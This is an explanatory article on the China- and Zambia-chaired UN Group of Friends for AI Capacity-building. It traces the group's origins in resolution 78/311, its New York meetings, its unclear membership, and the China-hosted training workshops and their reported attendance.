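# The UN Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building

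## Where the group came from and what it is for

The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building is an informal group of United Nations member states. China and Zambia co-chair it and opened its first meeting at UN headquarters in New York on 3 December 2024. Its stated purpose is to follow up on resolution 78/311, in which the UN General Assembly called in July 2024 for developing countries to get more help with artificial intelligence (AI).

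AI capacity-building means helping a country gain the skills, computing power, data, infrastructure and institutions it needs to develop, use and govern AI. Resolution 78/311 does not define the term. A year later, the UN Secretary-General wrote in *Innovative Voluntary Financing Options for Artificial Intelligence Capacity-building* (2025) that many countries lack the resources and access to design, build, deploy and use AI, and risk becoming mere consumers of technology that other countries designed, or suppliers of resources for it.

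### Groups of friends at the UN

At the UN, a "group of friends" is a set of states that work together to promote a cause. It has no founding treaty and cannot bind anyone, including its own members. It usually has no budget or secretariat.

Groups of friends began in peacemaking. The Universal Rights Group's *What are friends for* traces them to El Salvador, where the UN began mediating in the civil war in 1990. The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, brought together Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela to support the effort. All four cared about the outcome, and none was using the war to project power globally, which gave the UN standing with both sides that it would otherwise have lacked. The war ended with a peace agreement in January 1992, and similar groups soon formed for Haiti, Georgia, Guatemala and Tajikistan. Such coalitions are still a regular part of peacemaking, according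 to the International Peace Institute's *Minilateral Mechanisms for Peacemaking* (2025).

Most of the newer groups lobby. States founded at least ten in 2018 and 2019, on subjects including universal health care and sexual harassment. According to the Universal Rights Group, members hold events alongside UN sessions, deliver joint statements and press other governments to back particular resolutions. One of the best-known groups supports the "responsibility to protect", the principle that states must prevent genocide and other mass atrocities. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, in *Group of Friends of the Responsibility to Protect*, counts 56 member states plus the European Union, and acts as the group's secretariat. The Centre dates the group to 2008 and the Universal Rights Group dates it to 2005, which suggests that such groups are founded informally.

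Groups of friends also tend to become less active over time. The Universal Rights Group found that public information about their meetings often dwindles or stops. It saw more promise in groups with a narrow goal and an end date, such as one on UN reform that ran from 2004 to 2005. The AI group has a broad goal. Its leadership also differs from the El Salvador model because one of its chairs is a permanent member of the Security Council and a leading AI power.

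### Resolution 78/311

China tabled the draft on 25 June 2024 with 27 other states, including Zambia. None of the 28 was a Western country. The Assembly adopted the text on 1 July without a vote and without changing its substance. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) mentions four rounds of consultations among member states, so any concessions China made in them probably came before it tabled the draft.

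Chinese officials often cite the number of co-sponsors. The foreign minister, Wang Yi (2024), put it at 143 in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, which matches the UN's record. The General Assembly's catalogue entry for the draft lists 28 original sponsors and 117 additional ones, but Equatorial Guinea and Gabon appear on both lists, so the total is 143 of the 193 member states. The additional sponsors include the United States, Russia, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. India, Mexico and Argentina are on neither list, though sponsorship is optional and none of them forced a vote. Xinhua described the adoption as "over 140 countries saying yes", which is slightly misleading because the figure counts sponsors rather than votes.

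Before the United States supported China's resolution, the Assembly had adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in March 2024, which China co-sponsored. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two texts complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as about capacity, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Bloomberg (2024) emphasised rivalry more, describing each country as trying to write the rules for AI and to portray the other as a destabilising force. Both accounts can be right. Neither resolution is binding, so each country gave up little by backing the other's text.

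The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), has fifteen operative paragraphs. Most of them concern governments. The Assembly encourages states to write AI capacity into their national development plans, and it encourages the wider international community to increase financing and technical assistance. It asks developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", to offer more cooperation. Paragraph 5 has the fullest list of what that could mean:

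- policy exchanges, technical assistance and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms"
- training for workers and officials, through courses, seminars and workshops
- joint research, including voluntary international laboratories and AI capacity-building centres

According to other paragraphs, states should protect linguistic diversity in the training data for large language models, act against racism and algorithmic bias, and weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI. The text refers to human rights throughout.

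In paragraph 6, the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day of adoption, Fu criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He told reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. Yet the United States had co-sponsored the text containing that phrase. The paragraph names no country or measure, so each government could support it under its own interpretation.

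The Assembly wants the UN system to do research, map needs, report on progress and provide assistance that fits each country. It also calls for cooperation "through voluntary and transparent cooperation frameworks or initiatives". This is the closest the text comes to describing a group of friends, and the Assembly did not create or ask for one.

The resolution provides no money and sets up no fund. It encourages states to act but sets no quotas, and UN agencies are to work within their existing "mandates and resources". The only task with a date was the Secretary-General's report on the particular difficulties of developing countries, due at the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, and also to be done "within existing resources". No body is responsible for checking whether governments do what the Assembly encouraged.

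The resolution's preamble limits it to "the non-military domain". Fu said at the time that China broadly supported a separate resolution on military uses. In October 2024, 22 states, including the United States but not China, submitted one, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024).

### From Xi's initiative to the September meeting

The Chinese policy behind the resolution predates it. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles, at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. Fu's predecessor, Zhang Jun, then had the UN circulate it as a General Assembly document with his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

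Much of the initiative concerns rules on risk-based testing, data protection, ethics reviews and human control of AI. It also asserts that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have equal rights to develop and use the technology. Help for developing countries comes in the final paragraph, which also supports discussing a new international institution to govern AI within the UN framework. In 2025, China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

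The initiative is sharper in tone than resolution 78/311. In it, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The closest passage in the resolution is a line in the preamble expressing concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder innovation and cooperation. China focused the resolution on capacity-building and softened the rest, which produced a text that its main rival, the United States, could co-sponsor.

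In September 2024 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital cooperation. In *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*, Amina Mohammed called its AI provisions the first truly universal agreement on governing the technology. She said governments had committed in the Compact to set up an independent scientific panel on AI and had backed networks and partnerships to build capacity in developing countries. Member states also used the Compact to request the Secretary-General's report on voluntary financing, taking up the question of money that resolution 78/311 had left open.

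Mohammed was speaking on 25 September 2024 at a high-level meeting that China and Zambia held at UN headquarters during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. The meeting aimed to give member states a better understanding of AI, bridge divides and share the technology's benefits equally, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. The Serbian president and ministers from Indonesia and Zambia took part. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation* (2024) that more than 80 countries and international organisations attended.

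At the meeting, Wang Yi presented China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All and proposed a group of friends "to better implement the Resolution and the Action Plan". The group's purpose from the start was therefore to carry out both a General Assembly resolution and a Chinese government plan.

### The 2024 Action Plan

The plan, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), has five "visions" and ten actions for China. The visions are to connect AI and digital infrastructure, apply AI across industry, spread AI literacy and training, improve the security and diversity of data, and keep AI safe and controllable. Diplomats in New York can contribute most to the last vision, because it includes support for common risk-assessment frameworks and standards under the UN. They could also discuss the global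 data-sharing platform that China suggests under the data vision. Infrastructure, industry and training depend on ministries, companies and universities elsewhere.

The ten actions divide in a similar way when compared with the usual tools of a group of friends, which are meetings, joint statements and lobbying.

| China's action | Could a group in New York advance it? |
|---|---|
| Develop AI infrastructure and joint laboratories; carry out the results of the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future | In part: it can follow up the summit, but not build anything |
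| Cooperate on AI models and their use in health, farming, education and manufacturing | Hardly: this is work for companies and research institutes |
| Apply AI to green development, climate change and biodiversity | Hardly, beyond publicising examples |
| Set up a cooperation platform, industry exchanges and open-source communities | In part: it can introduce governments to firms and developers |
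| Run short and medium-term training and education programmes | Hardly: China runs and pays for its own courses |
| Hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025 | Only by spreading word of them |
| Raise public AI literacy, with attention to women and children | Hardly: this happens within countries |
| Develop language and data resources; counter discrimination | In part: it can promote shared principles |
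| Improve data infrastructure and the fair use of global data | In part: it can discuss rules for data |
| Align AI strategies; exchange policies and methods for testing and certifying AI | Yes: governments can do much of this in meetings |

Only the sixth action has a number and a date. It built on a first workshop that China had held in Shanghai earlier that September. Nearly everywhere else, the wording is that China "is ready to" cooperate. Neither the plan nor the resolution has a budget.

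The action plan is a Chinese document, not a UN agreement. Fu (2024), in *Letter dated 15 October 2024 from the Permanent Representative of China*, sent it to the Secretary-General for circulation and described it as a plan that China had drawn up to implement resolution 78/311. Circulation gives a text a UN document number but does not mean that other states have agreed to it. Commentary in China has not always distinguished the plan from the resolution. An opinion article, Global Times' *China's Capacity Building Action Plan provides strong support to UN's AI vision* (2024), called the plan the first document on AI capacity-building "passed by consensus", but it was the resolution that passed by consensus. The writer, a Chinese member of the UN's advisory body on AI, expected the proposed group to be a key part of advancing the Compact's work on AI capacity.

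### The aims at the founding meeting

The group first met ten weeks after Wang's proposal. Chinese state media reported that representatives of more than 80 countries attended. In *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation*, UN Web TV describes the meeting as a follow-up to resolution 78/311, the Global Digital Compact and the Chinese plan. The stated aims were to help member states "make good use of this platform" and to work jointly on "the visions and actions set out" for AI capacity-building. "Visions" and "actions" are the headings of the Chinese plan, not terms from the resolution.

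Fu described the aims more broadly. According to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, he said the group would foster partnerships, carry out practical actions and support sustainable development through AI. He set no targets. *From Divide to Synergy* (2025), in which the Permanent Mission of China to the UN summarizes a later event, is closer to the UN texts. It describes the group's purpose as building partnerships and implementing the resolution and the Compact, and presents the plan as a parallel Chinese effort.

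Lingua Sinica noted in *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* that Fu also cited Xi's 2023 initiative as the basis for the group's work. Fu appealed to "fairness and inclusiveness" and "multilateralism", which Lingua Sinica interpreted as terms that China uses to promote state-centred rules over norms built on individual rights or Western leadership. Wang's September speech partly supports that interpretation. He defined multilateralism as an AI governance mechanism within the UN, open to every country, and warned against judgments "based solely on one's own values". But a government could want training and computing power from the group without sharing China's view of governance.

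Zambia's stated aims were to bridge the AI divide and to support the UN's role in governing AI. China Daily attributes this statement to Emmanuel Pamu, a permanent secretary in the finance ministry, while Lingua Sinica attributes it to Prudence Kaoma, an acting permanent secretary in the same ministry.

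## Members, chairs and meetings in New York

### Members

Neither China nor Zambia appears to have published a membership list, terms of reference or a joining procedure for the group. The closest thing to an entry rule is in *China strives to facilitate global sharing of benefits from AI development* (He Yin, 2024), published a week after the launch in the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. The article says that China welcomed all countries "to join and participate in" the group's activities, but does not explain how a government joins or whether attending a meeting is enough.

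On 12 May 2025, China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, opened a workshop in Beijing for participants from nearly 40 countries and regional organisations. "Many of your countries are members of the group," he told them (Ma, 2025, *Developing AI for Good and for All to Answer the Call*), treating membership as something more than attendance. Some of the countries were presumably not members, so the ministry probably has a list, but Ma gave no total. *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025), a report from the same month by China's international state broadcaster, CGTN, describes the group as continuing to grow but also gives no figure.

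Press reports name countries that attended the group's meetings, which are not necessarily members. China Daily reported that more than 80 other countries attended the launch. Among those it named were the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia, as well as developing countries such as Brazil, Indonesia, Egypt, Ethiopia and Pakistan. The United States had co-sponsored the resolution behind the group and had obvious reasons to hear what China was planning, so its attendance is weak evidence that it joined. For the May 2025 event, CGTN named six countries, all from China Daily's list. The six did not include the United States or the United Kingdom, but both outlets were giving examples, so either country may still have attended.

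The most likely members are the 27 states that introduced the resolution with China, but this is a guess. Other informal groups publish their membership. For example, the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 to agree on principles for advanced AI, has a voluntary Friends Group, and Hiroshima AI Process' *Supporters* (2025) lists the countries and regions in it. Without such a list for the group that China and Zambia chair, outsiders cannot check whether it is growing or whether any Western government belongs to it.

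### What each chair does

China's Fu and Zambia's UN ambassador, Chola Milambo, both spoke at the group's events in May 2025 and May 2026. At the launch, an official from Zambia's finance ministry spoke in Milambo's place. Both He Yin and Lingua Sinica identify the official as Prudence Kaoma, so China Daily may have been mistaken in naming Emmanuel Pamu.

China does more of the organising. Its main partner is the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national body of scientists and engineers. CAST organised the 2025 event with the two countries' UN missions, and its international affairs department supported the 2026 meeting. Luo Hui, a senior CAST official, spoke at both. CAST's reports of the two events name five expert presenters, all Chinese, but CAST has an interest in publicising its own people and may have left out other presenters.

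Neither chair has published accounts for the group. China probably pays for most of the group's activities, since it hosts the training and a Chinese body helps to run the New York events, which are presumably cheap. In May 2025 Fu said that "China will hold regular Group of Friends activities" and did not mention Zambia. A year later he said that both countries would "mobilize more resources", but did not say how much or from whom.

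Zambia's contribution is mostly political. With an African co-chair, the group can present itself as a joint effort with developing countries rather than a Chinese aid programme. At the Beijing workshop, Milambo applauded China's leadership in AI and its readiness to share expertise (China Daily, 2025). Zambia has also signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as one of its officials told Ding (丁) (2026) in *中国倡议、多国参与！赞比亚科技部常务秘书谈AI全球共建共享*.

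Even so, the two ambassadors do not always emphasise the same things. "Capacity building is not a transfer, it is a partnership," Zambia's ambassador, Milambo, said in May 2026, according to Minlu Zhang's China Daily report *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI* (2026). Milambo wanted Zambia's use of AI to follow its own development priorities, and warned about gaps in computing power, data and financing. At the same meeting, Fu called for more cooperation on computing power, data and talent. Financing, which resolution 78/311 did not provide, was on Milambo's list but not Fu's.

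### Three meetings, or four

The launch on 3 December 2024 was the longest of the group's known meetings, with a UN Web TV recording of three hours and nineteen minutes. The office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy sent a representative. In a speech that went beyond capacity-building, Fu warned of conflicting rules, social risks and ethical challenges, and said that AI must always remain under human control. The meeting established the group, but neither China Daily nor the People's Daily reported a work programme.

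The next event, on 6 May 2025, had the theme "From Divide to Synergy". It was a side event of the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation, which opened the following day, according to China Daily. The China Association for Science and Technology's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation* (2025) names six people who gave addresses: Fu, Luo, the ambassadors of Zambia, Costa Rica and Spain, and the deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Two Chinese engineers, Gong Ke, a former president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, and Liu He, from a petroleum research institute, then presented practical uses of AI. The organisers had a conference room for 75 minutes, so the eight speakers would have had about nine minutes each even without discussion, although the association reported that national representatives took an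 active part.

The official list of seven topics for those 75 minutes includes engineering skills in Africa, the modernisation of traditional industries, open-source AI, China's work in developing countries and the role of the UN.

The meeting on 5 May 2026 was longer and had a narrower subject. UN Web TV's recording, *AI Empowering Engineering Capacity-Building*, runs nearly two and a half hours, and its page lists case studies, keynote remarks by scientists and discussion. Chen Jiachang, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, promoted China's open-source approach. Chen said China accounted for about 60 percent of the world's AI patents and its open-source communities had developed more than 170,000 multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

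Other speakers were more concerned with cooperation. The China Association for Science and Technology's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026) reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN technology envoy, called for international work to be based on policy, science and capacity-building. Luo wanted the group to move from "framework consensus" to "sector-specific deep dives". The engineering theme was a step in that direction, though the scientists' talks still ranged from disaster prevention to deep space computing. Zhang reported that participants from developing countries worried that unequal access to infrastructure and expertise would widen existing gaps.

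Fu announced that the group and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs would hold a regional workshop later that month. Zhang's article mentions regional workshops "in Africa and the Asia-Pacific", but according to the published text of the speech, a single workshop for those regions would be held in the Chinese province of Zhejiang.

Fu (2026) also said in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that the group had convened "four open meetings" in the two years since its establishment. Open meetings include invited countries and organisations that are not members. Only three are easy to identify, and the group was only seventeen months old at the time.

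Both discrepancies would make sense if Fu was counting from September 2024. He also credited the group with three workshops in China. The third took place in October 2025, according to *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), so his total must include the first, which China held before the group existed. The missing meeting is then probably the high-level one on 25 September 2024, which the ministry says China and Zambia co-hosted, and at which Wang Yi proposed the group. Fu may instead have meant an unpublicized meeting. If the September meeting is the fourth, the group itself had met three times in New York by May 2026.

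There is no clear sign that the group has met in New York since. Xinhua's *日内瓦“全球治理之友小组”举办AI向善普惠发展研讨会* (2026) covers an AI seminar in Geneva on 7 July 2026, but a different body, the Group of Friends of Global Governance, held it. China Daily (2026) reported that Fu spoke about AI governance again on 31 July, but it is unclear whether the group was involved. On 26 October, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun listed the group's creation among China's contributions since 2024 and invited more countries to join WAICO, but did not mention any of the group's meetings.

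### Attendance

The headline figures seem to show a decline, from more than 80 countries to more than 70 and then more than 50.

| Meeting | Length | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024, launch | 3 hours 19 minutes (recording) | China Daily: more than 80 countries besides the hosts |
| 6 May 2025, side event | 75 minutes (scheduled) | CGTN: more than 70 countries, plus organisations. CAST: over 100 people from more than 70 countries and organisations |
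| 5 May 2026, engineering | 2 hours 29 minutes (recording) | CAST: over 120 people from more than 50 countries and organisations |

These figures do not establish a trend because they cover different things. The 2024 figure is for countries alone, while the 2026 figure combines countries with international organisations. For 2025, CGTN counted more than 70 countries and mentioned organisations separately, whereas CAST reached "more than 70" by adding the two together. One of them probably misreported the other's figure or one from a common source. Only CAST's figures for 2025 and 2026 can be compared on the same basis. By CAST's count, the total of countries and organisations fell between those years while the number of people rose.

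The occasions also differed, since a launch attracts governments curious about it and a technical meeting on engineering may not. All the figures come from the Chinese organisers or Chinese state media, and UN Web TV's entries for the 2024 and 2026 meetings do not include attendance. A list of participants would resolve most of the uncertainty, but the organisers do not seem to have released one.

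Fu also said in 2026 that the four meetings and three workshops had brought together "nearly 200 representatives from member states". By CAST's count, the 2025 and 2026 meetings alone had more than 220 participants in total, though some people may have attended both and not all of them represented governments. His figure probably covers only the workshops. The phrase "member states" doesn't clarify the Group's membership either, since at the UN it normally means members of the UN.

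### The questionnaire

In April 2025 China and Zambia sent a questionnaire to the wider UN membership and to international organisations, asking what they thought of the group and expected from it. On 6 May, Fu (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that the chairs had received "a lot of feedback", which he called very encouraging.

The chairs do not appear to have published the questions, the number of replies or the answers. On next steps, Fu said only that China would use the feedback to plan regular activities for policy exchange, knowledge sharing and practical cooperation. Those categories are so broad that almost any answers would have fitted them. The next identifiable New York meeting took place a year later.

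Five months after the launch, the group's chairs were using the questionnaire to ask other governments what the group should do, and Fu told the experts at the May event that he hoped they would "help us chart the way forward". This may well have reflected both a genuine wish to consult and a lack of plans beyond China's own. Published answers would also have been useful outside the group. Resolution 78/311 calls on the UN system to map countries' needs in AI, and a survey of the whole UN membership could have been a start.

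### The May 2025 summary

The summary of the side event, which the Permanent Mission of China to the UN and its co-organisers submitted to the UN's sustainable development website, is the fullest public record of what any of the New York meetings concluded. It follows a standard form, with a section for "key recommendations for action". The organisers entered five:

- uphold fairness and protect developing countries' equal right to develop and use AI
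- hold more practical exchanges and cooperation
- foster open dialogue, share resources and build frameworks for cooperation
- strengthen cooperation among scientists and engineers
- use AI to connect "ancient wisdom with modern innovation", on platforms where civilisations can share their perspectives

None of them commits anyone to act or specifies who should act, by when or with what money, and it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a government had followed them. The fourth comes closest to naming an actor, since CAST is an association of scientists and engineers, but it includes no particular project for CAST. The summary also does not mention the questionnaire, although the replies were already coming in.

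At least two of the five recommendations came from Fu's opening remarks rather than the discussion. The first repeats, almost word for word, his pledge about respecting the rights of developing countries. The second, to "conduct more practical exchanges and cooperation on AI capacity-building", is also his phrase. The other three may reflect what participants said, but the document attributes nothing to any country.

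The form called for recommendations for action, and the organisers could have proposed a course, a pilot project or a date for the next meeting without binding any government. It would be unfair to expect a treaty from a 75-minute side event, and organisers of such events do not negotiate their summaries with everyone in the room.

### Joint statements and UN texts

The group does not appear to have issued a joint statement or drafted a UN text. Resolution 78/311 predates the group, and accounts of the three meetings describe speeches and presentations rather than negotiations. A joint statement would help establish the group's membership, because such statements often name the countries behind them.

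In May 2026 Fu suggested that the group take a more political role by helping to advance two UN efforts, the Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and building consensus around them. He did not propose a text or a common position for its members.

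## The workshops in China

Fu said in May 2026 that the group had organised three workshops in China. If so, they are its most practical work so far. Each workshop brings foreign officials to a Chinese city for several days of lectures, visits and discussions. By September 2026 China had held four under the name "Workshop on AI Capacity Building". The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) ran a similar one in Hangzhou in May 2026, outside the numbered series.

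### Six days at Tsinghua University

The Beijing workshop of 12 to 17 May 2025 has the most detailed public record. According to Tsinghua University's *The Second Workshop on AI Capacity Building held*, the foreign ministry hosted it, the university organised it and the city of Beijing co-organised it. China Daily counted 37 representatives from 35 developing countries. Sun reported in *AI capacity building workshop kicks off in Beijing* (2025) that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union also took part. The 37 may be one person from each of the 35 countries and two organisations, but neither outlet gave a breakdown.

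Attendance is by invitation. During the next workshop, China Daily (2025) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson had described China as the host and the other countries' representatives as invited guests. How the ministry picks the countries, and whether their governments choose whom to send, does not seem to be public.

The Monday began with speeches by Ma Zhaoxu for the foreign ministry and Milambo for Zambia, followed by the university's Communist Party secretary and a vice mayor of Beijing. Gill, the UN technology envoy, sent a video. Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, then gave the keynote lecture. Ma promised that the rest of the week would include meetings with Chinese experts on AI development and governance, and visits to leading AI companies to see applications in education, travel, health care and daily life. He also encouraged participants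 to describe their own countries' experience. Without a published timetable, it is unclear how much time they had to do so.

On the Thursday of the October 2025 workshop in Shanghai, officials from countries including Indonesia, Egypt, Brazil and Zambia visited the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Chinese technology companies presented their products there and discussed the countries' needs with the officials, according to *AI for all* (Bi, 2025). The institute's director also invited the officials to take part in WAICO, which China had proposed three months earlier. On other days, participants visited robotics centres, universities and medical institutions and took part in cultural activities, according to *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025).

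The workshops are closer to study tours than technical courses. None of these accounts mentions programming exercises or assessed work. The format may suit an official drafting a national AI strategy who wants to see what another government has done, but it would not train an engineer. The company sessions may also help Chinese firms find customers, since some visitors presumably advise their governments on what to buy.

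### The other workshops and the UN's part in them

China held the first workshop in Shanghai from 3 to 6 September 2024, three months before the group's launch. *Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance* (Ma, 2024) described a programme of lectures, seminars, site visits and "dialogues with business leaders", much like the later one at Tsinghua.

Accounts of the UN's role in Shanghai differ. Ma said that China was delighted to "co-host" the workshop with the UN, and SHEITC's *The Workshop on AI Capacity Building Seminar held in Shanghai* (2024), from the city government, also describes the two as joint organisers. The opinion article in Global Times by a Chinese member of the UN's AI advisory body describes China as the organiser and the UN as a participant. The United Nations' *Activities of the Secretary-General in China, 2-5 September* records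 that António Guterres spoke at the opening ceremony of "a workshop", but does not mention the UN organising it. The speech is the only contribution that the UN's own record confirms, though UN staff may have done more behind the scenes.

In addition to Gill's video, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies sent experts to Tsinghua "to participate and provide guidance throughout", according to Ma, who did not describe the guidance.

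East China Normal University hosted the next workshop in Shanghai, starting on 20 October 2025. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, opened it, and the lecturers included Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The Chinese accounts name no UN speaker. Bi's headline calls it a "UNIDO-affiliated workshop", after the UN Industrial Development Organization, but the UNIDO affiliate was the research institute that participants visited on the Thursday.

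The UN was far more involved in Hangzhou. Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials*, which draws on the concept note, describes the workshop as organised by UN DESA in partnership with the Chinese government. The programme included a five-day study tour and focused on how governments regulate and coordinate AI and how small businesses can use it. The organisers invited about 20 senior officials. Li Junhua, the head of UN DESA, opened the workshop by video and linked it to the UN's 2024 survey of digital government, which found that very few countries had rules for the ethical use of AI in public administration (United Nations' *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*).

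The workshops returned to Beijing in September 2026, when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs held what it called the fourth in the series at Peking University. Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, said at the opening that capacity-building should not be "unilateral provision" and should help developing countries acquire the means to develop AI themselves, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure Al delivers sustainable value* (2026). Milambo had made a similar point in New York that May. The week still consisted of discussions, site visits and exchanges, a format in which China does most of the presenting.

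| Workshop | Reported attendance | The UN's reported part |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, 3–6 September 2024 | No separate figure | Guterres spoke at the opening; China called the UN a co-host |
| Tsinghua University, Beijing, 12–17 May 2025 | China Daily: 37 representatives from 35 countries | Video speech; experts present throughout |
| East China Normal University, Shanghai, from 20 October 2025 | Foreign ministry: officials from over 20 countries | None |
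| Hangzhou, late May 2026 | Digital Watch: about 20 places | UN DESA organised it with China |
| Peking University, Beijing, 7–12 September 2026 | Global Times: representatives from 37 countries | None |

### Whether the group organised them

The group cannot have organised the 2024 workshop, and the evidence suggests that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs organised the other three in the series. Tsinghua's account of the May 2025 workshop lists a host, organiser and co-organiser, none of which is the group, though Milambo spoke there as the group's co-chair. The ministry described the October 2025 workshop as a step in carrying out resolution 78/311 and the 2024 Action Plan, and did not mention the group.

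Fu's wording also changed. In May 2025, Fu cited the first seminars as proof that China leads "also with actions". By May 2026, Fu was crediting "our Group" with the workshops. No document appears to show that the group took over the work in between. The ministry probably runs the workshops and treats them as group activities when it speaks to the group.

The group's role in the Hangzhou workshop is less clear. Fu had announced the group as a co-host, but Li's opening message did not mention it or Zambia. Li thanked the Chinese government, Zhejiang Province, Zhejiang University and unnamed "partners". Digital Watch's account also names only UN DESA and China. The group may have helped to publicise the workshop or find participants, but so far only Fu's statement supports its role as co-host.

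### Counting the participants

On 6 May 2025 Fu said that China had already convened two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, with over 180 participants from more than 40 countries. But the Tsinghua workshop opened six days later, and China Daily counted only 37 representatives there. China has not explained the difference. Three readings could account for it, and all of them are inference:

- Fu included the Tsinghua workshop in advance, using the guest list. The 2024 Shanghai workshop would then have had more than 140 participants.
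- China had held another seminar in Beijing, outside the numbered series, and Fu left Tsinghua out.
- Fu counted everyone in the room, including lecturers, Chinese officials and company staff, whereas China Daily counted only foreign representatives.

The advance count is the simplest explanation, because the two cities match the workshops in the series. But if Shanghai had more than 140 foreign participants from some 40 countries, each country sent three or four people on average, which is odd because Tsinghua had about one per country. Fu may therefore have both counted in advance and used a broader definition of "participants", which would remove the discrepancy.

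Fu's May 2026 total of nearly 200, which probably covers only the three workshops, is roughly consistent with the earlier figure of "over 180". Officials from at least 20 countries attended in October 2025, and adding 20 people to the earlier figure gives slightly more than 200. Rounding could explain the excess, as could counting repeat attendees only once. However, the two totals do not corroborate each other, because Fu's office may have added the October participants to the old number. The change from "participants" to "representatives from member states" is also a problem for the view that the first total included Chinese staff. An attendance figure for Shanghai in 2024 would resolve most of these questions.

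### The 5,000 training places

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars in July 2026, to be provided over the next five years, an average of 1,000 a year. By Fu's count, the first three workshops reached fewer than 200 people in thirteen months. Filling 5,000 places would take about 135 workshops the size of the Tsinghua one, or 27 a year.

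Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China held the September workshop at Peking University to begin delivering the pledged places (Xinhua, 2026). If the 37 countries sent about one person each, as at Tsinghua, the workshop filled less than one percent of them.

China will therefore have to deliver most of the places in other ways, and it already runs other courses. In April 2026 its science ministry hosted a two-week programme in Shanghai for 21 people from 12 developing countries. CGAIG (2026), a Shanghai AI governance centre that supported the programme, lists 18 lecturers on subjects from steel production and seismic exploration to technical standards. In an article for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference (2026), a Fudan University researcher mentioned further courses for ASEAN, Central Asian and Arab countries. These courses have no evident connection with the group.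 Mao linked the September workshop to the 2024 Action Plan and WAICO, also without mentioning the group.

The UN aimed to train 10,000 people by the end of 2025 through its AI Skills Coalition, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.7*. That is twice Xi's pledge in much less time, but the two figures may refer to very different things. A place could be a week in Beijing, two weeks of technical lectures or a short class. China has not said what counts as a place, or whether one official who attends twice counts as two.

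### What the workshops changed

Most of the available evidence is praise from participants. At the Tsinghua opening, Milambo spoke of China's "humility and generosity", but he was there as co-chair of the group. A Kenyan official, John Nusu Nwamanzi, told China Daily that he hoped to take home insights into AI research and applications, but this was on the first day, before he could judge the workshop.

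The comments from Shanghai in October 2025 are more specific. Dmitry Barovik, a mathematics professor from Belarus, had visited several Chinese companies and universities and concluded that every big Chinese company could build a large language model from scratch. Ahmed Saleh, who directs innovation and international digital affairs at Egypt's foreign ministry, called three workshops in fifteen months "remarkably fast". He had also visited in May, presumably for the Tsinghua workshop, and had returned to strengthen cooperation between Egypt and China. Egypt's decision to send him again is better evidence than his compliment, because it took up an official's time. However, both men were guests partway through the programme, and the Shanghai government published their remarks. Neither described anything that his own country had done differently as a result of the workshops.

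Neither China nor the UN appears to have published an evaluation of any of the workshops, and no law, national strategy or joint project can be traced to one from public sources. Some effects may have gone unreported, such as an official making a useful contact at a Chinese laboratory or improving a draft data policy. The Hangzhou workshop is also too recent to have led to much.

The workshops may have had a diplomatic effect. Among the countries whose officials heard the pitch for WAICO in October 2025, at least Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Zambia later signed its founding agreement; Fortune (2026) names the first two. But all three might well have signed without sending anyone to Shanghai, since governments on good terms with China are likely both to attend its workshops and to join its organisations.

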